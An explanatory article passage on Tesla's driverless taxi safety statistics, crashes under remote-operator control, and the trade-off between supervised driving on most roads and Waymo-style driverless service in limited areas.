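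Tesla's first safety report on its taxis, in October, has stronger numbers. According to an AI-written summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the cars had driven 3.1 million miles without an injury, a distance over which human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes. If the benchmark is right, luck is a very unlikely explanation. However, Motorhead found a driverless crash in September that put someone in hospital. Perhaps it happened during a Cybercab test, which Tesla would have had reason to leave out. Even with one injury crash, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of doing this well.

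But the benchmark may make Tesla look safer than it is. DoNews reports that the service runs from 6 a.m. to midnight, so the cars weren't on the road in the early morning, when a larger share of drivers are drunk. They had also driven only 3.1 million miles, about a ninetieth of Waymo's distance. At the national rate we would expect 0.04 deaths over that distance, so we can't conclude anything useful about fatal crashes from the record.

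Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote employee was driving the taxi, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't go on by itself before the person took over. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox include no crash with a remote employee driving. Tesla lets its staff drive a stuck car remotely at up to 10 mph, and J3016 allows this at Level 4 if the car has already made itself safe. The crashes show that rescuing a car this way carries risk. They also complicate the statistics, because Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five.

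### Can owners stop watching the road?

As of autumn 2026, no Tesla owner could let the car drive unsupervised. In October the company promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars "next year", and Musk has made similar promises since at least 2019. Mercedes-Benz has offered a Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic in California and Nevada.

Tesla also said it might deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) argues that the buyers couldn't use them. An owner can't supervise a car that has no controls, and Tesla doesn't yet let an owner's car drive without supervision.

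A customer's Model Y and a Model Y taxi can therefore be almost the same machine at different levels of automation, because the customer has to notice the system's mistakes, while nobody on board the taxi can.

### Is it better to cover more roads or to remove the driver?

| | Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | Tesla taxi | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 2 | 4, as certified by Tesla | 4 |
| Who watches the road? | The driver | The system | The system |
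| Where does it work? | Most roads in approved countries | Parts of some cities in Texas and Florida | Parts of about 15 American cities |
| Scale | 1.74 million subscriptions | 558,000 driverless miles in its best week by mid-October | 3.9 million driverless miles a week in spring |

A Tesla can already do most of the steering and braking in rural Montana, where Waymo may not offer rides for many years. Teslas rely on cameras, which are cheap enough to put in every car the company sells, and they drive on far more kinds of road than a taxi fleet does. If the software became good enough to drive without supervision, Tesla could in principle release it to more than a million cars at once, while Waymo would still be preparing one city after another. The growth of Tesla's taxi service in 2026 makes this more believable than it was a year earlier.

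Tesla also says that supervised driving is safe. In the second quarter of 2025 it reported one crash every 6.69 million miles with Autopilot in use and one every 963,000 miles when its cars were driven without it, according to Fortune (2026). Some of that gap exists because drivers tend to use Autopilot on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla now estimates motorway and other driving separately and argues that comparing its own cars with and without FSD is the fairest test. That comparison may be a good reason to use FSD, but it still measures the system together with an attentive driver, so it can't show what would happen if the driver fell asleep.

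A simple calculation supports the view that removing the driver is the hard part. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. A typical American, who drives about 13,000 miles a year, would have to catch one or two mistakes a year and might reasonably think the car was ready to drive alone. A driverless fleet covering 558,000 miles a week would make about 56 mistakes a week, with nobody in the car to catch them. A system can therefore seem finished to its users long before it is. As mistakes become rarer, people also find it harder to keep watching for them, and a name that suggests they don't need to makes this worse.

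Tesla's history supports this side. Its customers could use FSD on most North American roads by the end of 2022, but the company did not send out its first taxis without a monitor until January 2026, in one city. It used Waymo's methods to do so, including service areas, remote staff and city-by-city expansion. Wide coverage may still have helped Tesla grow faster once it started. If Tesla releases unsupervised driving to its customers in 2027, the best test of its approach will be whether they can use it on any road or only inside set areas.
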